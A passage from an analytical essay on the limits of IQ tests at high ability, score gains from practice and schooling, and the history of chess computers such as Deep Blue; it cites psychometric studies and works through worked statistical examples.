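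The evidence that narrower abilities predict chess skill better than general ones is also stronger than Gwern allowed. He argued that specific abilities add some predictive power beyond general intelligence, but less than general intelligence itself provides. In the meta-analysis, numerical ability explained 12% of the variance in chess skill, about twice as much as fluid reasoning did. The two figures come from partly different sets of studies, so the comparison is imperfect, but numerical ability also stood out among the Austrian players. Still, 12% is much less than we would expect if chess skill depended on the single exceptional talent that ragintumbleweed imagined. Of the three kinds of content, visuospatial ability had the weakest link to chess skill, although many people would have guessed it first.

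Another commenter objected to the decathlon comparison because they doubted that athletic abilities share a general factor as mental tests do, since training for strength may work against endurance. ragintumbleweed wasn't convinced that strength and endurance conflict. The objection is relevant to what IQ measures, but whichever commenter is right, a world chess champion could have a high IQ without having the highest.

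Gobet and Ereku (2014), in *Checkmate to deliberate practice*, use Carlsen against the practice theory in much the same way. They counted the years since each of the world's top eleven players had learned the game. Carlsen was first with a rating of 2881, about 100 points above the average of the other ten, but had played for only 18 years against their average of 24.6. If skill simply rose with practice, they argue, he should have practised more than the others. This is evidence against the claim that practice alone decides who is best, provided that years of play are a fair guide to hours of practice, which they may not be. It is very weak evidence against the more moderate claim that practice matters a great deal, because, by Gwern's argument, the best player needn't be the one who has practised most.

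## IQ tests at the top of their range

IQ tests cannot rank people at the very top, so nobody could establish whether a world chess champion also has the world's highest IQ. Unlike a chess rating, which has no ceiling, an IQ score compares a person with a sample of ordinary people, which contains hardly anyone exceptional.

### How a test gets its scale

Before releasing an IQ test, the publisher gives it to a norming sample, usually a few thousand people who match the country's population in age, sex, education and region. The publisher converts each raw score into a rank among people of the same age, and the rank into a position on a bell curve with a mean of 100 and an SD of 15. Someone who beats 97.7% of their age group gets an IQ of 130, because 97.7% of a bell curve lies below +2 SD. For a random sample of 2,000 people, the bell curve predicts these numbers at the top:

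| IQ | Distance above the mean | Rarity | Expected number above it in the sample | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 130 | +2 SD | 1 in 44 | 45.5 | Almost 100% |
| 145 | +3 SD | 1 in 741 | 2.7 | 93% |
| 160 | +4 SD | 1 in 31,600 | 0.06 | 6% |
| 175 | +5 SD | 1 in 3.5 million | 0.0006 | 0.06% |

A publisher would have to test about 950,000 people to find thirty with IQs above 160. The shortage of high scorers is worse than this suggests, because each age group has its own norms. The fourth edition of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, a widely used test, had a norming sample of 2,200 Americans in 13 age bands, most with 200 people each. Only about one in four bands of that size would be expected to include anyone above 145. Publishers therefore fit a smooth curve to the scores they have and extend it upwards, so an IQ of 150 is largely an extrapolation.

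IQ tests also run out of harder questions, so they can't distinguish between people who reach the maximum score, though those people may differ a great deal. Each part of a Wechsler test is scored from 1 to 19, with a mean of 10 and an SD of 3, so the highest possible score is 3 SD above the mean. If ten parts correlate at 0.5 on average, a person with the top score on all ten is about 4.05 SD above the mean on the total, which is an IQ of 161. The actual maximum on the Wechsler scales is 160.

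In 2008 the publisher of the children's version issued extended norms, which give credit for correct answers beyond those needed for a score of 19. They go up to an IQ of 210. On the bell curve, about one person in nine trillion would score that high. Far fewer people than that have ever lived, so the number can't be a rank in any real population. The extended norms may still put very able children in a sensible order.

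Measurement error also grows near the ceiling. A test with a reliability of 0.97 has a typical error of 15 × √(1 − 0.97), or about 2.6 points, but this is an average over everyone who takes it. In a common statistical model of tests, the information a question provides about someone's ability is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is their probability of answering correctly. This is 0.25 for a question they get right half the time and 0.0475 for one they get right 95% of the time. If all the questions are that easy for a person, the error in their estimated ability is about 2.3 times as large as it would be on questions they get right half the time, and a single careless mistake affects their score more than it should.

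Hobbyists have written "high-range" tests to get past the ceiling. The best known is the Mega Test by Ronald Hoeflin, which the magazine Omni printed in 1985. It has 48 very hard puzzles and no time limit, and people took it at home. About 4,000 readers sent in answers. The society associated with the test aimed to admit people at the one-in-a-million level, an IQ of about 171.

Nobody can check a one-in-a-million score against the general population, because a random sample of 4,000 people would have only a 0.4% chance of including even one person at that level. The Omni readers who spent weeks on hard puzzles weren't a random sample, and nobody knows how much abler they were than average, so their rank among themselves can't be converted into a rank among everyone. Hoeflin tried to link the scale to scores that readers reported from other tests, but most of those tests have ceilings well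 below that level. Nobody supervised the readers either, so a high score could also come from help or repeated attempts. The IQ numbers from a high-range test are therefore guesses, though the test may rank honest puzzle solvers in roughly the right order.

### Whether g weakens at high ability

Even a perfect test might depend less on general ability (g) at the top of its range. In 1927 Spearman reported that mental tests correlated at 0.78 on average among 22 children whom schools then classed as "defective", and at 0.47 among 78 ordinary children. He compared this to the law of diminishing returns in economics. Blum and Holling (2017), in *Spearman's law of diminishing returns*, define the law as the hypothesis that tests correlate less with one another, and depend less on g, in abler populations.

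If this is right, able people have more uneven abilities than less able people. Scores at the top would then diverge by more than a constant correlation predicts, so someone with a very high total would be less likely to be outstanding at any particular task.

Later studies mostly agree that mental tests correlate less strongly at higher levels of ability, but the size of the effect varies widely. Detterman and Daniel (1989) revived the idea with American norming samples for the Wechsler tests, in which subtests correlated about twice as strongly among people with the lowest IQs as among those with the highest. Deary and colleagues (1996) found only a small difference among more than 10,000 Irish schoolchildren. Tucker-Drob (2009) analysed 6,273 people aged 4 to 101 and also found that tests depended less on general ability (g) at higher levels of ability. Blum and Holling's meta-analysis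 of 106 articles supported Spearman's law of diminishing returns, as this pattern is known.

Some of this may happen because the tests are too easy for able people. Suppose two tests correlate at 0.5 in an able group, and half of the group gets the maximum score on each. The recorded correlation falls to 0.43, because people with different abilities get the same score. With ten such tests, the share of variance that the first general dimension explains drops from 55% to 48%, even though the people's abilities haven't changed. That would be enough to produce a modest version of Spearman's law. A test that is too hard has the opposite effect, because it lowers correlations in the weaker group, whose scores bunch at the bottom.

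Murray, Dixon and Johnson (2013) developed this objection in detail, using simulations to show that lopsided score distributions can make the law appear to hold when researchers split a sample into high and low scorers and compare the correlations. Researchers can avoid the split by modeling g as a continuous dimension, but they can still mistake a ceiling for a change in g unless they model the ceiling too. So the law is probably real, but the size of the effect is uncertain, and the largest estimates are the most doubtful.

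People sometimes treat the law as a claim about success in life. *Understanding the functional form of the relationship between childhood cognitive ability* describes it as the view that, past a certain level, differences in ability predict performance less well. That is a separate claim, because tests could correlate less with one another at the top while the total score still predicted achievement just as well. Finding out whether it does requires following very able people over time.

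### Following the top 1% from childhood

The same paper mentions a popular version of the claim, that the benefits of ability for things like creativity and academic achievement level off at an IQ of about 120. Ordinary school tests are a poor way to check this because so many children in the top 1% get nearly everything right. When Julian Stanley, a psychologist at Johns Hopkins University, started the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth in 1971, he gave children of about 12 or 13 the SAT, a college admission test for 17-year-olds. Children who had all scored near the maximum on tests for their own age scored across most of the SAT's range. In the study's early years, a 12-year-old who scored 390 out of 800 in mathematics was in about the top 1% of the age group, and one who scored 700 was in about the top one in 10,000.

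The study's researchers could then compare quarters of the top 1%. On a bell curve, the bottom quarter of the top 1% would average an IQ of about 136 and the top quarter about 147, only 11 points higher. Wai, Lubinski and Benbow (2005) followed 1,975 of the children for about 20 years and found that differences in ability within the top 1% predicted who would earn doctorates, high incomes, patents and tenure at a leading university. Later follow-ups added scientific publications, and the top quarter again did better than the bottom quarter. If ability stopped mattering at an IQ of 120, the two quarters should have done equally well.

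High SAT scores help people get into universities, so high scorers might achieve more even if the ability behind the scores made no difference afterwards. Park, Lubinski and Benbow (2008) partly dealt with this by grouping 1,586 participants by the level of their highest degree. Within each level, those with higher mathematics scores at 13 were still more likely to have a patent or a scientific publication. High scorers might still have had more encouragement or gone to better universities, and families who enter their children for a talent search aren't typical.

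*On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation* (Terviö, 2023) cites a study that linked Finnish military records, which cover most men, to patents. About 7% of men with the highest score on a test of visual patterns were inventors, compared with less than 1% of those who scored below the median.

Even scores at this level fall far short of determining who succeeds. Kell, Lubinski and Benbow (2013) reported that 44% of 320 people who had scored in the top one in 10,000 before age 13 had doctorates by their late thirties, compared with about 2% of the general population. In a second group of 259 equally able children, from a Duke University talent search, 37% went on to earn doctorates and 9% held patents. Most people in both groups had no doctorate, and many had other plans. This is ordinary tail divergence, since the score predicts achievement well but most of achievement depends on other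 causes. The idea that ability stops mattering above an IQ of 120 looks wrong for science, and it probably appeals to people partly because of tests that can't distinguish between people in the top 1%.

### The Nobel laureates whom Terman turned away

The American psychologist Lewis Terman began an earlier study of this kind in 1921. He selected 1,528 Californian children, most with IQs of 140 or more on the Stanford–Binet test, and he and his successors followed them for the rest of their lives. Many had distinguished careers, but none won a Nobel prize. Two boys whom Terman tested and rejected, William Shockley and Luis Alvarez, later won the prize in physics. Critics often cite them as proof that IQ tests miss genius.

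Terman's cutoff missed two future Nobel laureates, which is only weak evidence against the test, because even a strong predictor can miss most top performers when it selects a small group. Güllich and colleagues report that athletes who reach international junior championships are 49 times as likely as others to reach the senior ones. Yet most senior international athletes never reached the junior championships, because well over 99% of young athletes don't. If Terman's cutoff took the top 1% of children, and a child above it had 50 times the odds of a Nobel prize, about two thirds of future laureates would still come from below it. Two laureates chosen at random would both come from below it 44% of the time.

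Warne, Larsen and Clark (2020) simulated Terman's selection and reached a similar conclusion. Nobel prizes are so rare, and the IQ cutoff was so high, that Terman's study was likely to miss future laureates even if its scores had been perfectly reliable.

The test may also have contributed. The Stanford–Binet relied heavily on verbal questions, so a boy with exceptional spatial ability could fall short on it. That would be a failure of construct validity, but the result could have occurred without one. Two laureates are too few to show how much the choice of questions mattered.

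### Early stars and adult stars

Güllich and colleagues argue that range restriction and regression to the mean can't explain the negative correlation they found between early and peak performance among the very best adults. Early on, 330 Nobel laureates in physics and chemistry had lower citation rankings than 1,595 nominees who never won. Chess players who ranked in the world's top three as adults peaked 48 rating points higher than those who ranked fourth to tenth, but had been 62 points lower at age 14.

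The chess comparison covers only 24 players. If their ratings at 14 had a standard deviation of 100 to 150 points, the standard error of the difference would be 42 to 63 points, so a gap of 62 points could easily be due to chance. Chance is a poor explanation for the results in science and sport, where the samples are much larger.

Michel Nivard, quoted in Punditokraterne's *Selektions bias* (2025), attributes the reversal to selection. This explanation, an instance of Berkson's paradox, works only if early performance affects who gets into the sample. It probably does in science, where a researcher can earn a Nobel nomination through a long and famous career or through one late discovery.

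The review includes many studies of young and less elite performers in which better early performance goes with better later performance. Rutgers' *What Happens to Early Youth Sport Stars?* (2026) therefore sensibly advises parents to accept that most adult stars weren't child stars, but not to conclude that early success does harm.

The review reports that children in the top 1% of cognitive ability at 12 and people in the top 5% of earners in their mid-thirties are "99% different people". This figure needs the same care, because the second group is five times as large as the first. Even if ability at 12 predicted earnings perfectly, the groups would be 80% different. They would be 99.2% different if ability and earnings were unrelated, and about 97% different if the correlation were 0.3.

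The 99% figure is poor evidence that the relation between childhood ability and a very high salary is either weak or strong, although taken literally it suggests that ability barely predicts such a salary. The calculation combines 2,329 gifted children from one study with a separate data set of nearly 3.9 million people, so small differences between the samples could change a figure this close to 100%. Many of the most able children also choose university research, which rarely pays a top salary. Studies that measure ability and earnings in the same people are much better evidence.

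### Ability among top earners

*The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) compared the military test scores of about 59,000 Swedish men with their later earnings. Ability rose with wages over most of the range, but above about €60,000 a year it levelled off at roughly one standard deviation above the mean. The top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them. According to Fortune (2023), the researchers concluded that family resources or luck are more likely than ability to explain extreme success.

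The level of the plateau is unsurprising, because if ability and earnings followed a bivariate normal distribution with a correlation of 0.4, the top 1% of earners would average 1.07 SD above the mean in ability. But in that model average ability keeps rising linearly with earnings, so tail divergence doesn't explain why it levels off in the Swedish data.

Luck could make cognitive ability plateau among top earners if luck has heavier tails than ability. Oikofuge's *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners* explains the theory that the Swedish study drew on, from a 2012 paper by Denrell and Liu. In their simulations, an early success makes the next success more likely. Very skilled people gain little from this because they would succeed anyway, but a moderately skilled person with a lucky start can overtake them. Moderately skilled people are far more common,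 so they fill the highest ranks, and the most successful people end up less skilled on average than somewhat less successful people.

The Swedish test's low ceiling could also flatten the line. Sweden's military converted the results into a nine-point scale, as *The Swedish military conscription register* describes. Norway's military uses the same kind of scale, and everyone above the 96th percentile gets a 9, according to *Cognitive Abilities and Educational Attainment as Antecedents of Mental Disorders*. A man with an IQ of 127 therefore gets the same score as one with an IQ of 160.

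But this ceiling is too high to explain the plateau, because the average top earner is well below it. If the men in an income group average +1 SD with a spread of 0.8 SD, about 17% of them belong in the top category. Counting all of them as +2 SD lowers the group's average by only about half an IQ point.

Finnish data provide a better check, since Finland's military also uses a nine-point scale. Terviö matched the test scores of 336,000 men to their earnings at the same ages, 35 to 45. The Finnish and Swedish curves look very similar below the top tenth of earners, but the Finnish curve gets steeper within the top tenth. The average man in the top 1% of earners was at the 80th percentile of ability, 12 percentiles higher than the average man at the 90th percentile of earnings. Replacing the nine categories with nearly continuous scores hardly changed the shape of the curve.

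Bratsberg, Rogeberg and Terviö then extended the analysis to Finland and Norway, with more than 350,000 men in each country. According to their abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024), ability rises fastest among the highest earners in both countries. The top 1% scored about 1 SD higher than men with median earnings, close to the level of the Swedish plateau. So the top 1% are about equally able in all three countries, but the men a little further down are less able only in Finland and Norway.

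Terviö considered several reasons for the difference and found none convincing. Business owners can take their income as capital gains, which the earnings data leave out, and the two countries may classify such income differently. Swedish men took the test before military service began, so some future high earners may not have tried hard. Either explanation would work only if it affected the top tenth of earners and almost nobody else. In the Finnish data, the statistics office replaced each wage in the top 1% with the median for that group, which hides any decline within it.

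The evidence from Finland and Norway makes it unlikely that ability generally stops rising with income at the top. Sweden may be a real exception, or its data may misstate the scores or earnings of its richest men, but a test ceiling alone can't explain the Swedish result.

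## Test scores that practice raises without raising general ability

People can also raise a score directly by practising for the test. The higher score is then evidence of greater general ability only if the practice has also improved their performance on other tasks. Psychologists call this effect transfer. In *Cognitive training*, Gobet and Sala call it near transfer when the tasks are closely related, as when learning algebra helps with geometry, and far transfer when they are only loosely related, as when learning algebra helps with Chinese. A rise in g should produce far transfer, because g contributes to performance on every kind of mental test.

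Thorndike and Woodworth (1901) proposed that training on one task transfers to another to the extent that the two share elements. If they are right, near transfer should be common and far transfer rare.

### How researchers look for a gain in g

The most direct way to test whether practice raises general ability is to train people on one task and test them on many others, before and after. A control group has to take the same tests twice, because retaking a test raises scores by itself. A passive control group is given nothing to do between the tests, while an active one does another activity that looks equally worthwhile, so that the trained and control groups both expect to improve and try equally hard.

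Researchers who have only test scores can look at which subtests improved. Each subtest has a g loading, roughly its correlation with g. If g rises by d standard deviations and nothing else changes, a subtest with loading λ should rise by λ × d. If g rises by 0.5 SD, for example, a subtest with a loading of 0.8 should gain 0.4 SD, and one with a loading of 0.4 should gain 0.2 SD. The gains should therefore correlate positively with the loadings. A negative correlation suggests that people got better at something other than g.

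### Taking the test again

According to *Automatic- and Transformer-Based Automatic Item Generation*, a review of computer-written test questions, people who retake an identical test gain 0.37 to 0.42 SD on average, or about 6 IQ points. With an alternate form, they gain 0.22 to 0.23 SD, a little over 3 points. New questions do little to reduce the gain from practice if they differ from the old ones only on the surface. Some of the gain remains years later.

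*Response Time Reduction Due to Retesting in Mental Speed Tests* lists three possible causes of improvement on a retest. Ability may have risen, something irrelevant such as nerves may interfere less the second time, or people may have learned skills that only help on that test. The second score is the better measure for someone who was nervous the first time, but the first score is better for someone who has since learned how the puzzles work.

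Jan te Nijenhuis and colleagues combined 64 retest studies of nearly 27,000 people in *Score gains on g-loaded tests* (2007). After correcting for statistical artefacts, they estimated a correlation of −1.00 between a subtest's score gain and its g loading, which is how strongly it reflects general ability (g). The subtests that depended most on g improved least, and the team concluded that the gains contained no g.

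That number is less conclusive than it seems, because score gains can correlate negatively with g loadings even when g rises. Suppose g rises by 0.3 SD, and three subtests have loadings of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. Their scores rise by 0.24, 0.18 and 0.12 SD from g. If people also pick up test-specific skill worth 0, 0.20 and 0.40 SD, the total gains are 0.24, 0.38 and 0.52 SD, which correlate with the loadings at exactly −1. The team's conclusion about retesting is very likely right anyway, since an hour or two with some puzzles is unlikely to help anyone with unrelated tasks. But a negative correlation is much weaker evidence against a rise in g when the changes take years.

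### What coaching does to the group above a cut-off

Suppose a million people take an IQ test that would measure ability perfectly if no one were coached. Coaching has added 10 points to the scores of a random 100,000 of them without raising their ability.

| Cut-off | Uncoached people above it | Coached people above it | Coached share of the group | Share who are there only because of coaching |
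|---|---|---|---|---|
| 115 | 142,800 | 36,900 | 21% | 12% |
| 130 | 20,500 | 9,100 | 31% | 23% |
| 145 | 1,215 | 980 | 45% | 39% |
| 160 | 29 | 43 | 60% | 56% |

Coached people are 10% of the test-takers but 31% of those who score above 130, and three quarters of the coached people in that group would have missed the cut-off without coaching. Coaching lowers the group's average ability from 135.6 to 132.9. If a school with 22,750 places raises its cut-off to about 131.8 to avoid admitting extra people, roughly 5,000 of those places go to coached people instead of more able people.

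Practice distorts who passes more at higher cut-offs, because the bell curve falls proportionally faster further above the average. Ten extra points multiply a person's chance of passing 115 by 2.3 and their chance of passing 160 by about 14. Yet scores still correlate with ability at 0.98 across all one million test-takers, so a researcher who checked the test on ordinary test-takers would see almost nothing wrong.

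Raising test scores through practice without raising general ability is an example of causal Goodhart. The harm comes from coaching only some people. If coaching raised everyone's score by 10 points, their ranking would stay the same, and the test publisher could remove the gain by setting new norms.

### Rising scores between generations

Publishers have had to re-norm IQ tests because average scores rose by about 3 points a decade for much of the twentieth century. This trend is called the Flynn effect, after the political scientist James Flynn, who documented it in the 1980s. At that rate, the average person would outscore about 84% of people from fifty years earlier. Either general ability rose enormously, or the same answers no longer indicated the same level of ability.

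Psychologists test the second possibility by checking for measurement invariance, the condition that a given score reflects the same ability in every group tested. In the usual model,

subtest score = starting level + loading × ability + error.

Invariance requires each subtest's starting level and loading to be the same in both generations. If the starting level of one subtest has risen, a younger person will tend to outscore an equally able older person on that subtest.

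Wicherts, Dolan and colleagues (2004), in *Are intelligence tests measurement invariant over time?*, ran this check on five data sets. Three were new and came from the Netherlands, covering an adult Wechsler test from 1967 to 1999, an aptitude test from 1984 to 1995 and a children's test from 1982 to 1993. The other two came from earlier studies by other researchers. Invariance between generations did not hold, and some but not all subtests were biased in this way. Part of the Flynn effect is therefore not a rise in the abilities the tests were designed to measure, but this finding doesn't establish how large the remaining part is.

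Generational gains in IQ scores also appear to be smaller on tests with higher g loadings, but the evidence is weaker than for retesting. Te Nijenhuis and van der Flier (2013), in *Is the Flynn effect on g?*, estimated a correlation of −0.38 between g loadings and gains, from only 11 data points in five papers.

Giangrande, Womack and colleagues (2026), in *To g or Not to g?*, studied score gains among 1,187 twins in Louisville, Kentucky, who took three successive editions of the Wechsler children's test between 1957 and 1999. They estimated that a general factor rose by 3.1 points a decade, then checked whether each subtest had gained more or less than its loading on that factor implied. Eight of the 11 subtests had. Puzzle-like subtests such as picture arrangement mostly rose more than expected, and verbal ones such as vocabulary rose less. The model fitted the data poorly by several standard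 measures, so the 3.1-point estimate is shaky. The unevenness of the gains is better established, because most earlier studies found it too.

Some psychologists call such gains hollow. Giangrande and colleagues reply that g is a statistical summary, not intelligence itself, and that nobody dismisses the effects of a brain injury because those effects don't follow g loadings. This is a fair answer to the claim that uneven gains are worthless, but someone who uses a total IQ score to predict performance on unfamiliar tasks still needs to know how much of that score reflects general ability.

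Scores can also fall. Oberleiter, Patzl, Fries and colleagues compared three representative samples of German secondary school students, 19,474 in all, and found that figural reasoning scores fell by about 5 IQ points a decade between 2012 and 2022. Their tasks did pass the check for invariance, so the decline is unlikely to come from a change in what the scores measure. But they used only one type of task, so they could not tell whether general ability fell.

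### Training working memory

Working memory, the ability to hold and manipulate information briefly, is closely related to reasoning, so psychologists hoped that training it would make people more intelligent. In a dual n-back task, people see squares in changing positions while hearing letters, and respond when either the position or the letter matches the one from n steps earlier. The program raises n as they improve.

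Susanne Jaeggi and colleagues reported in *Improving fluid intelligence with training on working memory* (2008) that training working memory raised fluid intelligence. *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity* describes the design, in which four groups trained for about 25 minutes a day over 8, 12, 17 or 19 days and took visual pattern-completion tests before and after. They improved more on those tests than the controls did, and training explained 7% of the variance in the final scores. People who trained for longer gained more, as one would expect of a real effect.

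But the control groups were passive, so the trained groups may simply have tried harder on the second test. The outcome was also measured with only one kind of puzzle, so the gains could reflect better reasoning in general or just better performance on visual patterns.

A later experiment, *Failure of Working Memory Training to Enhance Cognition or Intelligence*, dealt with both problems. Young adults did 20 sessions of dual n-back or 20 sessions of tracking moving objects, and a third group did neither. Both trained groups became much better at their own task and were still better six months later, but they didn't improve on any untrained test, including several tests of intelligence and working memory.

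Reviewers then disagreed about how to combine such results. In a 2015 meta-analysis of n-back training with the same main title, *Improving fluid intelligence with training on working memory*, Au and colleagues found an average benefit of 0.24 SD, or 3.6 IQ points. Melby-Lervåg and Hulme objected that it left out relevant studies. According to the Psychonomic Society's *Training of intelligence*, they also objected that it ignored differences between the groups before training and mixed studies with active and passive controls. Adjusting for the initial differences cut the benefit to 0.13 SD, and it was no longer statistically significant in the studies with active controls. Au's team disputed the reanalysis. In *Working Memory Training Does Not Improve Performance on Measures of Intelligence* (2016), Melby-Lervåg, Redick and Hulme pooled 145 comparisons from 87 publications on working-memory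 training of all kinds. They found reliable gains on other working-memory tasks right after training, but concluded that the training did not improve scores on intelligence tests.

*Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training* (Sala, Aksayli and colleagues, 2019) combined 14 meta-analyses with 21,968 participants. The activities studied included video games, music, chess and games involving exercise. Gobet and Sala report that the average far-transfer effects ranged from 0.04 to 0.19 SD before corrections, and from −0.03 to 0.02 SD when the analysis used only comparisons with active control groups and corrected for unpublished failures.

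The early results looked so good partly because most experiments were small. Sala and colleagues report a median group size of about 20 people, but a study needs about 175 per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.3 SD. With 20 per group, an estimate must exceed about 0.6 SD to be statistically significant, so any positive result that made headlines had to be large.

Gobet and Sala conclude that far-transfer effects do not exist. This looks close to right for the programmes in these studies, although corrections for unpublished studies are uncertain and there could still be a tiny benefit. The studies provide much less evidence about changes that take years.

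### Chess lessons in schools

Many schools teach chess in the hope that it will make children smarter. Chess players have a higher average IQ than non-players, but that doesn't show that chess raised it, because brighter children may be more likely to take up the game and keep playing.

A trial in England tested the effect of chess lessons by randomly assigning whole schools to receive them or not. It involved 100 schools and 4,009 pupils (Education Endowment Foundation, *Chess in Primary Schools*). In 2013/14, Year 5 children in the schools assigned to chess, aged nine or ten, had 30 hours of lessons from an experienced player, usually in place of subjects such as music or PE. The main outcome was pupils' mathematics attainment in the national tests of June 2015, a year after the lessons ended. Jerrim, Macmillan and colleagues (2017), in *Does teaching children how to play cognitively demanding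 games*, report no evidence of an effect.

This is much better evidence than most chess studies offer. The other schools had no substitute activity, which would normally favour the chess group, yet the chess group did no better. If half the schools had lessons and differences between schools made up 15% of the variance in mathematics scores, the standard error would be about 0.08 SD. The trial could then rule out the large benefits that enthusiasts hope for, but not a benefit of 0.1 SD. It also tested mathematics rather than IQ, and a benefit could have faded within the year. But a lasting rise in general ability should have improved mathematics scores, and a short-lived rise would be a poor reason to give up music.

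### What schooling raises

The strongest evidence that experience can raise intelligence comes from ordinary schooling. In *How much does education improve intelligence?*, Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018) combined 142 estimates from 42 data sets covering 615,812 people. They included only studies that tried to separate the effect of schooling from the tendency of brighter children to stay in school longer.

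| How the studies isolated schooling | IQ points per extra year |
|---|---|
| Compared people with different amounts of education, adjusting for an earlier test | 1.2 |
| Used laws that made children stay at school longer | 2.1 |
| Compared children born just before and just after the cut-off date for starting school | 5.2 |

The last figure needs the most caution because many of those tests covered reading, arithmetic and other things that schools teach directly. The gain was 6.2 points on those tests and 3.8 on the rest. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob also found no study that checked whether these gains lasted into adulthood. The first figure may be too high, because if the earlier test was unreliable, adjusting for it removes only part of the original difference in ability, and the rest looks like an effect of education. *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability* found a smaller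 effect of higher education after allowing for this. The laws provide the most convincing evidence, since they kept children in school regardless of ability. In Norway, one such reform raised the IQs of young men by 3.7 points per extra year of school.

Schooling almost certainly raises IQ scores, but most of the studies looked at separate tests and can't show whether it raises g. *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability* (Ritchie, Bates and Deary, 2015) examined this question in 1,091 people from the Edinburgh area, most of whom had taken an intelligence test at 11. At about 70 they took ten tests. The study compared three models, in which education raised g alone, both g and some particular skills, or only particular skills. The third fitted best, with direct links from education to seven of the ten tests. The strongest link was to memory for stories.

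This only slightly favours an effect on particular skills. All three models fitted the data about equally well on the usual absolute measure, and only a finer comparison favoured the last one. A general benefit could also have faded in the half-century after these people left school. And a benefit that appears on seven tests out of ten is fairly broad, even if it doesn't match the tests' g loadings.

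The opposing evidence includes an experiment in the former Yugoslavia, in which Radivoy Kvashchev trained secondary school students in creative problem-solving for three years. Across 28 tests, they gained an average of about 7 IQ points more than the controls. According to *We Can Boost IQ*, reasoning and acquired knowledge improved about equally. That pattern is closer to what a rise in g would produce than anything in the working-memory studies. This is only one experiment, but three years of teaching is a far stronger treatment than 19 days of n-back.

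Employers and universities may care less about whether schooling raises g than about whether an IQ point gained at school predicts as much as any other. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob knew of no study that had tested whether the extra points themselves lead to better work or health.

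## Chess computers and the belief that chess required general intelligence

Researchers can assume that any human chess player, strong or weak, can also hold a conversation and learn a new card game, but they can't assume this of a chess computer. Yet for decades many computer scientists expected that a machine would need general intelligence to beat the world champion.

In 1958, Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, three pioneers of artificial intelligence, gave the best-known version of the belief that chess required general intelligence. Chess is too complex for anyone to work out completely, and they wrote that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". They allowed that someone might instead find a trick that was very effective but worked quite differently from human thought, as the wheel works differently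 from the leg. A machine that used it would teach us little about the mind, but they saw no sign of such a trick. Simon had also predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world champion within ten years, according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon*, but it took forty.

People believed chess required general intelligence because humans need memory, planning and judgement to play it well, and they assumed a machine would need them too. The belief didn't depend on the correlation between IQ and chess skill, which is modest. All the evidence came from humans, so applying it to computers risked extremal Goodhart, in which a relationship fails outside the range where it was observed.

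### How Deep Blue won

In May 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, 3½–2½. Its method was close to the trick that Newell, Shaw and Simon had thought unlikely.

A program of this kind lists its legal moves, the opponent's replies to each, its own answers to those replies, and so on to some depth. An evaluation function then scores each final position, giving higher scores to positions that are better for the program. The program works backwards from these scores, selecting the best move for whichever side is to play at each step, and plays the move that leads to the highest score.

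Looking ahead in chess is difficult because the number of positions grows exponentially. With about 40 legal moves in each position, looking six moves ahead for both sides means examining 40¹², or about 1.7 × 10¹⁹, final positions. Deep Blue examined roughly 200 million positions a second, so this would have taken it about 2,700 years. A technique called alpha–beta pruning avoids most of this work. Once the program finds one reply that makes a move worse than an alternative it has already examined, it can skip all the other replies to that move without changing its decision. If it examines the best moves first, it needs to examine only about 2 × 40⁶, or 8 billion, positions, which would take Deep Blue 41 seconds. Deep Blue typically reached about this depth in the three minutes it had for a move, and went much deeper in lines with checks and captures.

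Deep Blue's speed came from 480 chips that IBM's engineers designed to generate moves and evaluate positions. The evaluation function used about 8,000 features, such as king safety, and the engineers set many of the weights by hand with advice from grandmasters. They also gave the machine a library of openings and tables of perfect play for endgames with few pieces.

Almost none of this was useful outside chess. The chips could generate only chess moves, and the 8,000 features described only chess positions. Searching ahead is a general idea, but it was already decades old, and it needs exact rules and a good way to score positions, which most problems outside games don't have. Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues note in *LLM CHESS* (2025) that some algorithms from computer chess have succeeded elsewhere, but that the engines (the programs that choose the moves) can't generalise.

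In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, the Yale computer scientist Drew McDermott (1997) admitted that only a year earlier he had told students that computers were many years away from challenging the best humans. He agreed with the many commentators who said Deep Blue wasn't intelligent, but thought their usual reason, that the machine just calculated, was a bad one. His own reason was that it could do nothing but play chess, and couldn't even discuss the game it had just won.

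### McCarthy's racing fruit flies

John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", blamed competition for much of this narrowness. In 1965 the Soviet mathematician Alexander Kronrod had called chess the *Drosophila* of artificial intelligence, after the fruit fly that geneticists breed because it is cheap and what they learn from it applies to other animals. McCarthy liked the comparison, but he complained in a draft (McCarthy 1989) that chess programming had become more of a sport and a business than a science. In *AI as Sport* (1997), a book review published a month after Deep Blue's victory, he imagined that geneticists had spent their time since 1910 breeding flies to race. They would have learned some science, he wrote, "but mainly we would have very fast fruit flies".

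The review describes three human methods that computer chess had abandoned or never developed:

- People consider only a few promising moves. Early programs did the same, but they sometimes discarded good moves, and around 1969 programmers switched to examining every move. (McCarthy later heard that Deep Blue did discard some moves deep in its search.)
- People reject a move because a similar one failed in a similar position. One early Soviet program could do this, while later programs rejected the same bad moves millions of times.
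- People divide the board into regions, analyse each one and then consider how they interact. McCarthy suggested imagining chess on a board 8 squares by 32, where humans would play almost as well as usual but programs would be unable to search deeply.

Dropping the first two methods was the right decision for a programmer who wanted to win tournaments, but a bad one for anyone who hoped to learn how thinking works. Tournament results were what brought attention. This is a Goodhart effect on a whole research field. Chess strength had been used to measure progress in understanding intelligence, but once people competed on it, they found ways to improve it that taught them little about intelligence. McCarthy's remedy was to hold tournaments with severe limits on computing, such as one second per move on identical machines.

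McCarthy was right that the chess approach wouldn't work for Go, which has up to 361 legal moves in a position. He also thought that dividing up the board was absolutely necessary, but programmers don't seem to have to build this in. In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, with a neural network that wasn't programmed to divide the board, although it may have learned to do something similar.

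### AlphaZero's general method and narrow players

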